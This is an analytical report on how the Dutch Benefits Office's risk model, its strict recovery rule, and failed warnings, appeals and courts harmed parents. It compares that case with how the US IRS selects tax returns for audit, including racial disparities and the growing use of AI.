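In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 parents, 100 of whom have paid €200 too little towards their childcare. Each of these 100 is in the same position as the parent in the earlier example, who loses €12,000 under the strict reading and €182 under a proportionate one. The office can check 200 files. It either draws 100 from each group or uses a model that picks 180 from A and 20 from B. In both cases, one in ten of the checked files contains the €200 gap.

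| | Group A loses | Group B loses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal draw, strict reading | €120,000 | €120,000 | €240,000 |
| Model, strict reading | €216,000 | €24,000 | €240,000 |
| Equal draw, proportionate reading | €1,820 | €1,820 | €3,640 |
| Model, proportionate reading | €3,276 | €364 | €3,640 |

The model shifts the losses towards group A, and the strict reading makes them 66 times as large. The model leaves the total unchanged only because it is no better than chance at finding gaps. Under a harsh rule, a more accurate model increases parents' losses. If half of the 200 files it picked contained a gap, the strict reading would cost parents €1.2 million.

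The ministry's account is the most plausible of these for parents the model flagged, but they were a minority of the victims by the official count. The model's childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019 concerned 20,022 people. Even if the office had wronged all of them, they would be less than half of the 43,753 parents the state has recognised as victims. By January 2024 the state had recognised 4,451 of the people reviewed, about a tenth of the later total. These figures leave out the model's first eight months, and the true share would be higher if the state has recognised too many parents. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with an account that puts the algorithm at the centre.

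The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry committee spread the blame most widely, across lawmakers, officials and courts. It treated the model as one of several cases in which the state violated privacy and equal treatment. In its foreword, the committee wrote that the events resulted from what individuals chose to do, failed to do or looked away from, and were not a natural phenomenon. It added that some people had made a difference by speaking up.

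Scholars disagree more about what took away officials' choices than about whether officials had any. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the scandal a textbook example of biased officials using biased software and being unlikely to override its advice. The claim that officials were unlikely to override the software goes beyond the evidence, given how many flagged parents the reviewers cleared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also draw on an older concern in public administration, which they trace to Bovens and Zouridis (2002), that digital systems replace the judgement of frontline officials.

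Dutch reviewers lost their say over the size of a repayment because the office read the law as an all-or-nothing rule. They could still send a parent a reminder letter, but often did not. Neither the risk score nor the all-or-nothing rule prevented them from sending one, although the office's policy of questioning people less beforehand may have discouraged it.

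## Why did warnings, appeals and courts not correct the flagged cases?

Reviewers' colleagues warned managers, parents objected to reviewers' decisions and then went to court, and the National Ombudsman investigated, but the Benefits Office kept reclaiming whole years of benefit until October 2019.

The office could be wrong about whether a parent had met the conditions, or about whether it had good reason to suspect her in the first place. Most of the people who examined these cases looked at whether she had met the conditions or at how the office had communicated with her. Few checked whether the suspicion was justified. That mattered most when the suspicion alone did the damage, as when the office stopped payments to all the customers of one childcare agency.

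### Doubts inside the office

In August 2009, the crash team on childcare fraud advised the managers to give uneasy staff somewhere to take their questions. That could have shown the managers early on which work instructions staff thought were wrong. The managers seem to have been slow to act. According to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), a study for the Ministry of Finance, the office assigned a new technical coordinator in September 2016 to build a structure for professional advice. Other parts of the tax administration already had one.

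Staff also had little to gain from speaking up. Monique van de Bospoort, who was responsible for the review teams from 2016 to 2019, told the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry that employees had to follow set instructions and were assessed on whether they did. An employee who correctly applied a bad instruction would therefore have been assessed well, even if a parent was harmed as a result. Staff also had to process a large volume of payments. In 2011, about 600 permanent employees and nearly as many temporary ones handled almost eight million a month.

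Nobody at the office properly examined the purpose and overall output of the risk-classification model until late 2019, although the State Secretary for Finance wrote that staff had begun to do so in 2018. The comparison of the 1,000 highest scorers with everyone else used information the office already held about applicants, so the office could have made a similar comparison years earlier.

The state secretary also concluded that future models would need a proper exchange between data specialists and the reviewers who check claims. Reviewers had not known why the model flagged a file, so they could not report that an indicator kept pointing to honest parents. They could also assume that the specialists had tested the indicators. But the specialists used the reviewers' decisions as examples of correct and incorrect applications, and took them as evidence that the indicators worked.

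### What happened to the Palmen memo

In late 2016 a member of the office's management team asked Sandra Palmen, a lawyer and the new technical coordinator, to look into CAF 11, the investigation in which the office had stopped the benefits of a childminding agency's customers. The National Ombudsman had begun asking questions about it. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected the office's appeal against a judgment in favour of one of the parents. Palmen put her advice in writing two days later.

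She wrote that the office had investigated without work instructions and had stopped the benefits of 300 people on the wrong legal ground, without due care and without giving reasons. Their objections had then lain untouched for two years. She advised the office to uphold the complaints and offer some form of compensation.

According to PwC, one of the managers considered the memo important but wanted a sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. The revised version said only that the office could or should have made a different choice. The management team discussed the memo at an away-day on 14 March, but nobody passed it to the team's secretary for filing. It had no date, sender or addressee, which later made it hard to find.

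The managers responded to the warning by agreeing to improve how the office made decisions in such investigations, and a working group finished new process charts in June 2018. They also opened talks with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The talks broke down because the office would pay compensation only after parents had handed over evidence that they were entitled to the benefit. The lawyer wanted a single settlement for all the clients and questioned the demand for evidence, which had caused so many of the problems. The lawyer suspended the talks in June 2017, and another attempt later that year also failed.

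By insisting on this condition, the office was still asking parents to disprove a suspicion it had not substantiated. In March 2019 the state secretary for finance, Menno Snel, still assumed there had been signs of fraud by the parents as well as the agency.

In May 2019 the head of the tax administration asked a team leader to assess the CAF 11 file. The team leader reported on 4 June that the case had started with municipal health service reports that supposedly pointed to fraud. Investigators had not followed up those reports as the tax administration's own audit handbook required, and their records were scattered and incomplete. The investigation did not justify what the office had then done to the parents. The office had stopped their benefits nearly five years before the team leader's report.

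Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. A colleague put the question to Palmen, who sent her memo again the same day. Officials mentioned the memo in a draft briefing sheet for Snel, but on 7 June they replaced the draft with a sheet that omitted it. PwC found no clear explanation. Some of the officials it interviewed thought the memo was left out because it had never reached the top of the ministry. That would be a poor reason, since the Government Audit Service concluded that top officials had known about the problems since February 2014.

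The ministry gave parliament part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, according to its covering letter to PwC's study, *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021). In December 2024, Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

### Checks that had to pay for themselves

The office also had a financial reason not to search thoroughly for its own mistakes. In the summer of 2013, it drew up a "business case" for stricter supervision with the finance ministry's budget inspectors. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry puts the cost at €33 million a year, of which €25 million went to the Benefits Office and €8 million to the Ministry of the Interior for the population register and the government's login system. The Ministries of Social Affairs and the Interior each paid half and expected to save at least as much through benefits the office did not pay out.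 The office used the money to set up four IST teams, which reviewed the model's cases, and to hire about 100 people for this work.

The teams found little fraud but still had to earn back their cost, so they concentrated on errors. The model's childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019 cut benefits by an average of €4,488, or about €19.5 million a year in total. Those cuts would have more than covered the €16.5 million a year that Social Affairs had put in, if the ministries counted them in full. Stopping a benefit over a missing signature would have counted towards the target as much as stopping a fraudulent one.

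In September 2018 the office was falling short of its target, and the managers ordered 2,000 extra high-amount checks. Van de Bospoort explained that any group of files contained some incorrect claims, and that those in the high-amount group brought in more money. To carry out 1,000 extra checks, the office took staff away from objections, and in December it postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay helped the 2018 result, because any wrongful recoveries the office had to reverse would count in the following year. The managers wanted to drop the business case but thought the ministries would be easier to persuade after a year on target. In 2020 the advisory committee that had asked about the model's selections wrote that this kind of funding produced a form of moral corruption in public bodies.

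### What the ombudsman examined

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, can recommend a remedy but cannot overturn a decision. The ombudsman gave the office an early warning about the practice that later did so much harm in CAF 11. In 2009 several dozen parents and two childminding agencies complained that the office had suspended payments to an agency's customers because it suspected the agency. The office had no specific suspicion against the parents and did not warn them. When it later wrote to explain, it did not tell them they could object.

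In February 2010 the ombudsman ruled that the office had acted improperly in how it informed the parents and agencies. The office could have complied by sending better letters while continuing to suspend whole groups of parents. It used much the same approach in CAF 11 four years later.

In 2013 the deputy ombudsman pointed out that the model's nationality indicator could have a discriminatory effect. The obvious next step was to compare the people the model selected with all applicants, but the Staatssecretaris van Financiën mentions no such comparison before late 2019. The deputy had accepted the office's account of its own model, so the office could treat the matter as closed.

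The ombudsman's report on CAF 11 in August 2017 was much more forceful. The office had told parents to repay their benefits for 2012, 2013 and 2014, and would not accept new applications from them after 1 September 2014. Many objected but could not argue their case properly, because the office had not told them which documents were missing or wrong. The ombudsman concluded that the office had kept them in an impossible position for a long time. Even so, Snel's assumption in March 2019 suggests that the report did not lead the ministry to question the original suspicion.

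In an April 2024 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, the MP Stultiens read out a list of other outside warnings going back to 2005. It included a 2010 study which found that fraud came mostly from ignorance, and a 2014 plea by the ombudsman to give people the benefit of the doubt and not to demand impossible proof.

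### Objecting without knowing the accusation

A parent had six weeks to object to a decision. The office then had to reconsider the whole decision, so an objection was the cheapest and quickest chance to correct a mistake. According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, the office could leave objections untouched for as long as 18 months. Staff regularly skipped the hearing with the parent and did not reassess the whole case. In the meantime, the office had often already stopped or suspended the benefit, so the parent had to pay the childcare centre herself or take her child out.

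Parents often did not know what they had to disprove. The office did not tell them the basis for its fraud accusations, and sometimes nobody would speak to them on the phone. It also lost documents, so some objections that parents had sent on time looked late. Mohamed El Bali, who ran a childminding agency, testified that even registered post disappeared. The office would then suggest that something had gone wrong at its scanning centre in Heerlen, and the parent had to send everything again. Few parents had a lawyer, because the authorities often assumed they could handle an objection alone and gave them little or no subsidised legal aid.

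The intent or gross negligence label was even harder to challenge. Under the rules, officials could apply it on suspicion alone, and parents could not object to or appeal against a suspicion. From 2012 to 2019, between 25,000 and 35,000 people who asked for a personal repayment plan received the label. In December 2020 the state secretary reported that 94% of the labels in a sample of 110 files did not meet that year's standards. In most of these cases the files contained too little documentation to support the label or let anyone check it, so the sample does not show that 94% of the people were innocent.

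For thirteen days in February 2016, the national debt collection centre skipped the assessment to clear a backlog. It applied the label to anyone with a childcare debt above €3,000 for one year, or other benefit debts totalling €5,000 or more. About 920 people received the label this way. Amnesty International's account of automatic labelling above €3,000 probably refers to this episode. At other times, a debt above the limit was supposed to lead to an assessment, although the centre gave many of these assessments to staff who knew little about debt collection.

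The centre also automated some of its refusals. From March 2015 a program with built-in limits prepared its letters to debt counsellors, and staff no longer had to consider the grounds for refusing a debt settlement above those limits. Officials were clearly letting a computer decide, but the program applied fixed amounts that the centre had chosen and had nothing to do with the risk-classification model. The applicant could still ask for a review.

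### How the courts came to uphold full recovery

A parent who lost her objection could go to a district court, and either side could then appeal to the Council of State. The Council first interpreted article 26 of the benefits law in 2008, in a case about rent benefit. It held that a single defect meant the tenant had to repay everything, as was usual with subsidies. The same article covered childcare benefit, where the amounts were much larger.

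The early childcare cases made the strict reading look reasonable. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the president of the Council's judicial division, gave the Tweede Kamer's inquiry an example from 2011, in which parents had received €60,000 in a year and could account for only €1,600 of it. In a case from June 2016, by contrast, the father's childcare had cost €9,589.20, and he could not satisfy the court that he had paid the last €296.20.

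| | 2011 example | 2016 case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit received | €60,000 | €8,313 |
| Amount the parent could not account for | €58,400 | €296.20 |
| Repayment, strict reading | €60,000 | €8,313 |
| Repayment, proportionate reading | about €58,400 | about €257 |

The two readings lead to almost the same repayment in the first case, but in the second the strict reading makes the repayment 32 times as large. The judges adopted a rule when the gaps were enormous and kept applying it as the gaps shrank.

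The father in the 2016 case had shown that he withdrew €290 in cash, and the childminder had signed a statement that he had paid her €296, but the Council was not convinced because he had no receipts. The case was meant to be a small step towards leniency. At the office's suggestion, the Council let the office ignore "rounding differences", but the office measured these against the parent's own share of the costs. The missing €296.20 was 3% of the father's total costs but 23% of his own share. Parents on low incomes had smaller shares, so the same gap was a larger percentage for them, and the concession was least useful to the parents who had the most to repay.

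### Who was responsible for the strict reading?

The office and the Council each thought the other could have chosen a milder approach. Before the first childcare rulings, the state's lawyer had told the office that its reading was arguable, but that it had to consider all the circumstances of each case. The office argued for its reading in court and won. In February 2013, finance officials reversed their earlier advice and told their state secretary that the office should follow the ruling and recover more than the unpaid part of the parent's own share. They presented this as simply following the law.

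By then, people within the office had serious objections to the strict reading. Gerard Blankestijn, its director, kept to it because the Ministry of Social Affairs allowed no exceptions and he felt bound by the Council's rulings. Van Ettekoven told the inquiry that the office had always had room to depart from the strict reading. That is hard to reconcile with the Council's June 2016 judgment that the benefits law had no provision allowing the office to waive or reduce a recovery.

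Although the office was partly a reluctant follower, its representatives often defended full recovery in court, according to the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own case law that the inquiry quotes. They argued that parents would have no financial reason to pay their own share if the office reclaimed only the unpaid part.

Some district judges resisted, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague. In February 2014, two Rotterdam judges told the Council at an informal meeting how the rulings were affecting parents. One of them, Roeland Cooijmans, recalled that the room was silent. The Council responded only in its next judgment on appeal, which dismissed the district court's arguments without further explanation. The Council overturned the district courts' milder judgments whenever the office appealed, and from 2015 those courts almost stopped issuing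 them.

### What the judges did not see

The judges worked from poor files. Cooijmans found that the files contained little about the specific decision and few records of hearings. Van Ettekoven said the Council had often had to ask the office for more information, especially in the early years.

The office's representatives also gave the courts misleading information about repayment. They said parents could get a personal plan based on what they could afford, and that the office would not collect whatever remained after 24 months. In practice, the office deducted the debt from parents' other benefits and left some of their debts, such as student loans, out of its calculation. Parents with the intent or gross negligence label could not get a personal plan at all and risked the forced sale of their home. This only partly explains the judges' mistake, because they knew how much the office was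 reclaiming, and the Rotterdam judges had told the Council about the consequences.

In an ordinary appeal, the courts also had little reason to ask why the office had picked out the parent. They had to decide whether she had proved that she met the conditions, and it made no difference to that decision whether her file had been reviewed because of a risk score, a neighbour's tip or a link to an agency. A judge could therefore handle the case correctly, by the Council's standards, without checking whether the suspicion was justified.

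In the CAF 11 judgment of March 2017, however, the Council began to require more care before the office stopped an advance on suspicion of fraud. In April 2019 it struck down another decision to stop a parent's benefit. Officials later told PwC that this second judgment started the turnaround in how they viewed CAF 11. The rulings helped only a limited number of parents, but they suggest that the courts could have protected people sooner by asking what the suspicion was based on.

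On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the strict reading. It found that a parent who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to part of the benefit, and that the office had to weigh the consequences for the parent both when it set the benefit and when it reclaimed money. The Council relied on general administrative law that had been in force all along.

### What the judges conceded

When the 2020 inquiry criticised the courts, Van Ettekoven (2021) replied in a law journal that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on its legal reasoning. Later in 2021, both levels of the judiciary published reviews of their own work. Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer*, describes these self-assessments as very harsh. Most district judges had seen little room for a milder approach, even when they thought the outcome was disproportionate for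 the parent.

These judges had noticed that the results were unfair but followed the higher court anyway. No risk score had persuaded them that the parents were guilty. The Council's own judges had no higher court to follow. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the Council expressed regret for abandoning the strict line too late.

Many cases never reached a judgment. Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law who discussed the district courts' review, was shocked that appellants had withdrawn 21.2% of the appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at the hearing or afterwards. Some may have withdrawn because the office gave in. Other people never went to court, and the Tweede Kamer's inquiry thought it very likely that the office's failings had harmed many more people than those whose cases went to court.

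## How does the IRS choose which returns to audit?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has much the same problem as the Dutch Benefits Office. It pays the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to low-paid workers, who claim it on their tax returns. The IRS cannot check every claim and uses automated scores to decide which ones to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the credit goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. The government estimates that roughly a quarter of the payments are improper, which many observers attribute to complicated rules.

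About 19% of taxpayers claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) in 2014, but in recent years at least 40% of audits of individuals have been of EITC claims. This focus dates from 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

The IRS traditionally scored ordinary income tax returns and had a trained employee decide which high-scoring returns to audit. For most audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a computer program selects the returns, and no examiner reviews the selection.

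### The Discriminant Function score and the classifier

The Discriminant Function (DIF) score ranks individual returns by how likely an audit is to find an error. It was already an established way to select returns for audit when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed return selection in *Tax Administration* (1999). The statistical method behind the score uses returns that examiners have already checked to give each feature a weight, so that the total separates returns that needed correcting from those that didn't. For example, if errors were more common when business expenses were high relative to sales, a high ratio of expenses to sales would raise the score.

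The IRS selects some returns at random through its National Research Program, which draws taxpayers from set groups and audits their returns almost line by line. Between 2010 and 2014 it audited roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year this way, about 2% of all audits. These audits include people nobody suspected, whereas the Dutch model's first training set included cases from a fraud database.

When a return received a high DIF score, an employee called a classifier read it and either selected it for audit or accepted it as filed. In the early 2000s, IRS researchers used classifiers' decisions as the standard for testing a DIF formula for unreported income. They checked whether the formula gave high scores to the returns that classifiers selected and low scores to those they accepted. The test could not show whether the scores or the decisions were right, since that would have required audits.

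It is hard to tell how often classifiers simply followed the score. GAO found in 2015 that the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed did not always require staff to record why they selected or dropped a return, according to the trade publication Tax Notes. Managers may also have relied too much on the score. An older report in Tax Notes by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that returns with business losses of $100,000 or more were more productive to audit than those selected using DIF scores, yet the division still used DIF for most of its selections.

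TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that has replaced manual classification of individual returns in the small-business division. The model learns how the lines of a tax return normally relate to each other and identifies returns that may be wrong. It is trained on current returns, not past audits, so it does not reproduce the habits of earlier examiners. But an unusual return is not necessarily wrong, and a human classifier could have recognised an innocent explanation.

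The change freed 14 classifiers to conduct audits, which IRS managers expected to bring in another $26.1 million a year. According to TIGTA, the IRS had no process for checking whether its AI models performed better than the methods they replaced. The IRS therefore could not show that the replacement was better than the human check it gave up. TIGTA recommended measuring the models' results and using audit outcomes to refine them, and the IRS agreed to both, subject to staffing.

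### How the Dependent Database selects EITC claims

The Dependent Database has selected returns since 2001 and accounted for about three-quarters of EITC audits for tax year 2014. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) and Elzayn and colleagues describe a process with these steps:

1. Staff set the month's workload with planning software that predicts results from past audits. In recent years they have aimed to protect or collect as much money as possible with the staff available.
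2. The program applies its rules to incoming returns. It compares the children on each return with a federal registry of child support and custody orders and with Social Security records that link children to their parents. If the records contradict the return, the program flags it.
3. A scoring model predicts whether an audit would change the flagged return, and the program ranks the returns by score.
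4. The program selects returns from the top of the ranking until it has filled the workload, leaving out any that the IRS has already chosen for another reason.
5. The IRS writes to the taxpayer and asks for proof. In 2014, 94% of EITC audits were correspondence audits, which the IRS conducts by post, and about two-thirds began before it had paid the refund.
6. If the taxpayer replies, the IRS decides whether the documents support the claim. If no reply arrives in time, it generally disallows the claim.

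IRS staff shape the rules and the workload, but nobody has to look at an individual return before the program selects it for audit. An EITC claimant then has to send in proof, even if an employee could have cleared her by glancing at the return, whereas a Dutch reviewer could approve a flagged claim without writing to the parent.

The examiner who receives her documents works separately from the staff who write the rules and plan the audits. GAO does not report whether examiners see the risk score. Even if they don't, they have much the same reason to expect an error as the Dutch reviewers did, because most of their cases come from a program for finding risky returns.

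GAO found several weaknesses in the program. Some of its risk scores differed by the taxpayer's sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The scoring model used from 2009 to 2024 could also give a lower score to a return with more warning signs. It had 44 rules that predicted a change to the return, each with a confidence value, and it combined the values of the rules a return had triggered with the number of those rules. GAO does not give the formula, but an average would produce this problem. For example, a return that triggers two rules with values of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.85, while a return that triggers the same two rules and a third with a value of 0.4 would score 0.70.

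The outside records have gaps too. A grandmother can claim the credit for a grandchild who lives with her for more than half the year, but the Social Security records cover only parents and children, so the IRS cannot use them to confirm her claim directly. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the child support registry was not reliable enough to justify freezing refunds without a normal audit. It still uses the registry to select audits, and officials told GAO that the data are a strong sign of risk. It is reasonable to ask for proof because of a record too doubtful to justify refusing the money, but this protects only taxpayers who manage to respond to the request.

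### When silence counts as an error

The IRS judges its selections mainly by the no-change rate, the percentage of audits that leave the return unchanged. A low rate is supposed to mean that the agency is leaving honest taxpayers alone. But when a taxpayer does not respond to an audit that the IRS began before it paid the refund, the agency records the audit as a change. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the Dependent Database audits ended because the taxpayer did not respond.

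Suppose the IRS audits 100 people. Thirty never reply, and 14 of the other 70 prove that their returns were correct. The official no-change rate is 14%, but the rate among people who replied is 20%. If 10 of those who never replied were also entitled to their credit, the program picked 24 correct returns, and the official rate counts only 14 of them.

The scoring model learned from past audits, so if it treats a failure to reply as evidence of an error, it may learn to select people who are unlikely to reply, as the Dutch model may have done. GAO found some sign of this in the pilot of the scoring model that the IRS introduced in 2024. The new model had a lower no-change rate, but a high share of the audits it selected ended with no reply or insufficient documents.

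IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond. People on low incomes may also move more often, read less well or lack a bank account that would help them prove their income. The IRS pointed to earlier research suggesting that few people who did not respond would have qualified for the credit. Officials also estimated that counting a failure to respond as an error overstates errors to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. Even if that estimate is right, the practice would still make the selection look more accurate than it is. The IRS agreed to calculate the rate with and without these cases.

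### Unequal audit rates without data on race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race. To find out whether it audited some racial groups more than others, Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,627 audits, excluding random ones. The team included an IRS researcher and a Treasury economist, and the IRS gave some team members confidential information about how it selects returns.

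The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a given taxpayer is Black are 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.14. If her first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, her surname twice as common, and her neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.14 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a probability of roughly 77%. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

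The study then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- One method counted this taxpayer as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of another taxpayer. It understates the gap, because some audits of Black taxpayers end up in the other group's rate.
- The other fitted a straight line to the audit rates and read off the values at probabilities of 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap, because people whose names and neighbourhoods are most typical of Black Americans also tend to be poorer, which may raise their audit risk whatever their race.

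The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers tested this on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and found that one estimate was too low and the other too high.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. These figures imply roughly 12 to 17 audits per 1,000 Black taxpayers and about 4 per 1,000 others. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

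Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claims more often, but this explains only 15% of the racial gap in audit rates, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Nearly 80% came from differences among people who claimed the credit. The gap was especially wide among unmarried men who claimed children. GAO, citing the study, reports that the IRS audited Black men in this group at about 14 times the national rate and other men in the group at about 6 times.

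IRS officials have told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, regardless of demographics. The agency did not meet that standard in 2014. When Elzayn and colleagues sorted EITC claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than non-Black claimants in every group.

Gaps in the data may partly explain why Black taxpayers are audited at a higher rate. Social Security records lack the father's Social Security number more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. When a father claims a child and the IRS cannot confirm from these records that the child is his, his return is more likely to be flagged. The IRS told TIGTA that such gaps had probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers.

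### How the target changes who gets audited

A selection model also depends on what its builders ask it to predict. The old scoring model predicted whether an audit would change a return, regardless of the amount. The Dependent Database also looks mainly for wrongly claimed credits, which are only one way of underpaying tax. Two hypothetical EITC returns show how much this matters:

| | Parent who may not qualify to claim a child | Self-employed parent who may be hiding income |
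| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error | 60% | 40% |
| Credit wrongly claimed, if there is an error | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Other tax underreported, if there is an error | $0 | $8,000 |
| Average credit an audit would recover | $1,800 | $800 |
| Average total an audit would recover | $1,800 | $4,000 |

Each average is the chance of an error multiplied by the amount. A model that predicts either errors or wrongly claimed credits would choose the first parent, while one that predicts total underreported tax would choose the second.

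Elzayn and colleagues tested how this affects the racial gap by building their own selection models and running them on nearly 72,000 random research audits. They needed random audits because ordinary ones show errors only on returns the IRS had already chosen. Models designed to find wrongly claimed credits selected Black EITC claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, while models designed to find the most underreported tax selected them at a lower rate.

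This is because the largest amounts came from self-employed people who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often broke the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim.

Part of the gap in audit rates therefore reflects real differences in one type of error, wrongly claimed credits. If detecting them is a legitimate goal in itself, even a perfect model would produce some difference in audit rates. But the gap was larger than these errors could explain. The study also suggests that the IRS could narrow it and still detect nearly as much money in wrongly claimed credits.

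The strongest practical objection to changing the target is the cost of examiners' time. The simulations kept the number of audits the same, but business income takes longer to check than a child's address. If the first audit in the example takes four hours and the second takes twelve, the first recovers $450 an hour and the second $333. An agency short of examiners might then prefer to audit the first parent even if its only goal were to recover money. The IRS's early tests were more encouraging. In September 2023, then-commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Congress that changes to selection would probably increase the return on each audit and reduce the disparity.

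### What changed after 2023

Werfel acknowledged the racial disparities in May 2023. The following year the IRS replaced most of the old scoring model but kept the rest of the Dependent Database process. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) describes two machine-learning pilots that the IRS also developed. One would replace the Dependent Database's rules on where children live and how they are related to the taxpayer. The other, which started in August 2024, looks for incorrect business expenses on returns that also claim refundable credits, and so tests the study's argument about targets. The IRS has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, with more success for mothers than for fathers.

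The quickest change was in the number of EITC audits. These are the figures for the division that handles most of them:

| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 |
| All audits started | 248,133 | 246,628 |
| Planned full-time staff for EITC audits | 926 | 380 |

EITC audits fell by 53%, but the division started almost as many audits overall as before, and nearly all the audits it had planned were of people with incomes below $400,000. Halving EITC audits also doesn't by itself make selection fairer. If the IRS cut audits of Black claimants and other claimants by the same percentage, the gap in percentage points would shrink, but the ratio of their audit rates would stay the same.

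TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS wanted to wait until most of the audits had closed before estimating the race of the people it had selected. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

The IRS manual *Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires several regular checks. Staff revise the program's rules each year, partly in response to feedback from examiners, which the Dutch reviewers had no channel to give. At the start of each filing season, staff examine samples of selected returns to check that the rules work correctly. The director in charge of the selection criteria must certify each year that selection is impartial and fair, and must attach a risk assessment for any requirement that was not met. This creates a written record, but the director is certifying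 a process that he or she is responsible for.

### More AI and fewer people

The IRS workforce fell by 25%, and the Treasury's leaders expect AI to make up for some of the lost staff, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). By May 2026 the agency had lost nearly a third of its audit staff and was signing new contracts for AI and machine learning (Money, 2026). Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 than the year before (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). The IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount barely changed, and in October its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

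The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. In most of them, the AI gives a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case. These figures don't measure how many audits each tool starts, however. The Dependent Database alone can select tens of thousands of people without anyone reviewing the individual choices.

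The staff cuts also removed people who could question the models. The IRS research office lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. A later report found that the IRS was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

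Fewer auditors may make the models worse. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would give them less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to retrain the models when tax law changes. They might not deploy one model for ranking returns, because the program it was meant for may no longer have the staff to audit them.

The IRS's random research audits offer the best evidence of whether it is choosing the right people to audit. The agency has been testing AI to help select returns for these audits too, and GAO found its documentation of the models incomplete, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. If a model makes some taxpayers more likely to enter the sample, researchers need to know by how much so they can correct for it. Otherwise, the sample won't represent taxpayers as a whole.

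## When have automated flags at the IRS led to sanctions without a proper check?

In the early 2000s the IRS froze hundreds of thousands of tax refunds a year on suspicion of fraud, usually without telling the taxpayers. The fullest account is in the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2005 Annual Report to Congress* (2005). The Advocate is an ombudsman within the IRS who helps individual taxpayers and reports to Congress each year without prior review by the commissioner. Her office, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, later found some of the same problems in how the IRS bans people from claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

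### Refunds frozen on suspicion of fraud

The freezes came from the Questionable Refund Program, run by Criminal Investigation, the law enforcement arm of the IRS. In 2004 its data-mining software screened more than 100 million returns, and the program's systems flagged about 500,000 as potentially fraudulent. The IRS delayed each of those refunds for a week while staff tried to verify the taxpayer's wages and withholding. Examiners released the refunds that clearly did not involve fraud and froze the rest, the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported.

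If staff could not review a return within the week, they could temporarily freeze it. A staff shortage could therefore lead to a flagged return being frozen before anyone had checked it. If staff concluded that a return was fraudulent, the IRS also automatically froze the person's refunds in later years, until she had filed a certain number of returns that Criminal Investigation considered legitimate.

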